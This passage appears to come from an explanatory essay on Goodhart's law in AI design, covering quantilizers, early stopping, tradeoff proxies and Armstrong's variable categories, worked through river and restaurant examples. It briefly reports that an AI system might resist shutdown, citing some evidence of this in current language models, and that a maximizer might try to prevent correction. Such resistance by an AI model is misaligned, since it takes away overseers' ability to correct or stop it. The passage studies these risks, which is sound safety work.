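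A quantilizer protects the river only through its base distribution, which comes from human behavior. People rarely drain rivers, so their behavior carries information about the river that is missing from all of the agent's hypotheses. The earlier proof that no combination of the hypotheses' scores can protect the river doesn't apply, because a quantilizer also uses the base distribution. But if the people it imitates have been draining rivers for decades, the quantilizer will drain them too.

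*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to choosing from a heap of apples. If only one apple is rotten, a random choice is probably safe, while the most extreme search may leave only bad apples to choose from. The paper then asks where a trusted distribution would come from, and how designers would estimate its expected cost or choose an acceptable level of risk. If they can accept an expected cost of r and ordinary behaviour costs c, the formula requires q to be at least c/r. Designers therefore have to estimate the average harm from variables that nobody has named. Allowing more risk will also seem to improve performance, possibly until a sudden failure. A quantilizer may also have no reason to ensure that the agents it builds are quantilizers.

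The guarantee also covers only one choice at a time. If the agent with q = 0.01 draws a new plan each year, the 1% chance of emptying the river grows to about 63% over a century.

In the comments on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, a reader objected that if we ranked every possible arrangement of Earth's atoms, even the top 1% would mostly be worthless. Demski replied that a quantilizer's base distribution covers actions or plans, so a random draw is more like a robot sending random commands to its motors than a random arrangement of atoms. Demski added that a quantilizer is likely to keep the world in familiar conditions only if its own actions are the main thing that could disrupt them, which may not be true if other powerful AIs exist.

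Demski also likes that a quantilizer can safely optimize harder as its utility function gets more reliable. In the formula, if better knowledge halves the expected cost c, designers can halve q. Demski sees this as a reason to doubt that uncertainty alone ever makes unlimited optimization safe. *AISC team report* reaches a similar position from the Bayesian side. In one of its simulations, proxy scores track true value for some actions but are nearly uninformative for others. An agent that is wrong about which actions are which can still be misled, so the team considered weaker optimizers. Cross and colleagues also favour designs like quantilizers, partly because when people discover a mistake, these designs may be easier to redirect than a maximizer, which might try to prevent the correction.

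### Stopping when things get worse

Neth describes a simpler strategy, "chill optimization". People build the best proxy they can, let the agent optimize it, and stop if life starts getting worse. Then they look for a better proxy and try again. They only need to know whether true utility is going up or down, so they don't have to measure it precisely or measure every attribute. This strategy may never reach the best state, and it may bring no improvement if things get worse immediately, but it ends optimization before the damage becomes extreme.

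That is a much weaker requirement, and nobody has to name the missing variable to meet it. But people have to notice the decline in time, which is hard near the best state. In the recommender example, suppose the system passes (5, 5, 5, 5) and continues to about (5.5, 5.5, 4.4, 4.4). The proxy has risen by 10%, while true utility has fallen by about 0.6%. Anyone relying on a general sense of how things are going would probably miss such a small drop.

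Delays make the problem worse. Suppose an agent moves one unit of water a year from the river to crops, and the harm to fish takes two years to show. The extra crops appear at once, so for two years people see only improvement. They notice the first loss in the third year, when the agent has already taken three of the river's four units. With a delay of four years, they notice it after the river is empty. If the fish have died out by then, stopping will not bring them back.

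Even when people see a decline, they may not know what caused it. Neth points out that a natural disaster or a hostile group could make things worse while the agent is helping. Good luck can also hide harm the agent is doing. Institutions may have legal reasons to keep the agent running, and an AI system might resist being switched off. Neth notes some evidence of such resistance in current language models, though it's unclear how much is role-play, and considers shutdown a more tractable problem than designing an ideal proxy for every state.

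Quantilizing and early stopping would work better together than separately. An agent that stays close to ordinary behaviour usually does less damage before anybody notices, which leaves more time to stop it.

### Would naming every variable be enough?

Suppose the search for missing variables succeeds, and the agent's utility function increases with every attribute people care about. Cross and colleagues call such a function a tradeoff proxy, because it can differ from people's values only in how it trades one attribute off against another.

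Their result depends on the Pareto frontier, the set of states where you can't increase one attribute without reducing another. Theorem 6.1 applies when the set of feasible states is bounded. For any utility level η below the best feasible one, some tradeoff proxy pushes true utility down to η or lower exactly when the frontier contains a state with utility η or lower. The proxy must do this for every optimization method and every starting distribution, in the limit of strong optimization.

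One example is an AI that runs a restaurant. Its utility function includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and it has accurate data on each. With a fixed budget, it can buy expensive ingredients for a few good meals or cheap ones for many bad meals. At one extreme, the restaurant serves as many meals as possible and nobody is satisfied. By the theorem, some utility function that always increases with satisfaction still ranks this state highest.

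The same thing can happen to the river. The function 2x + y + z gives positive weight to crops, industry and the river, but its highest score is at (12, 0, 0), where true value is 12. That is as bad as the result for the agent that ignored the river. The river emptied for the same reason when the true function had a probability of 40%, because the river's average weight was 1.2, just below the 1.3 for crops.

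A complete list does guarantee that an agent valuing every attribute will not waste resources, because waste is never on the frontier. In the water example, pouring away all 12 units would give a true value of 0, but no tradeoff proxy can take it below 12. A tradeoff proxy can reach the worst feasible state only if the feasible set has an unusual shape, with at least one state that is neither better on every attribute nor worse on every attribute than any other state. Cross and colleagues give a rhombus as an example and consider such shapes unnatural. Like their other results, the theorem shows only that bad proxies exist.

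Armstrong describes another way a complete list can go wrong. *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* sorts variables into those that are good to have more of, those that are necessary (such as the existence of conscious minds), and those that become disastrous below zero (such as a scale on which negative numbers mean suffering). Armstrong's formula adds up the good variables but counts their sum as zero if any necessary variable is negative. Each potentially disastrous variable v contributes −e^(−v), which is near zero when v is large and hugely negative when v is far below zero.

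Suppose the good variables add up to 100 and a necessary variable m stands at 1, so true utility is 100. If the designer treats m as just another good variable, the agent maximizes the total, which is 101. If the agent can then raise the good variables to 110 by letting m fall to −1, it will do so because the total rises to 109, but true utility drops to 0. Treating a disastrous variable v as an ordinary good is also a severe mistake. At v = −10, the true loss is about 22,000, but the agent counts a loss of only 10.

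Armstrong can tolerate careless numbers only if these categories are right. When goods trade off in proportion, a modest error in the weights can eliminate one of them entirely, as it did with the river. A designer who wants to keep some water in the river whatever the price of crops should therefore classify river water as necessary.

Designers who aren't sure where a variable belongs can include the uncertainty in the average. Suppose m has a 10% chance of being necessary and otherwise doesn't matter. The same trade then has an expected value of 0.9 × 110 = 99, compared with 100 for leaving things as they are, so the agent refuses it. If the designers had put the chance at 9%, the expected value would be 100.1, and the agent would accept.
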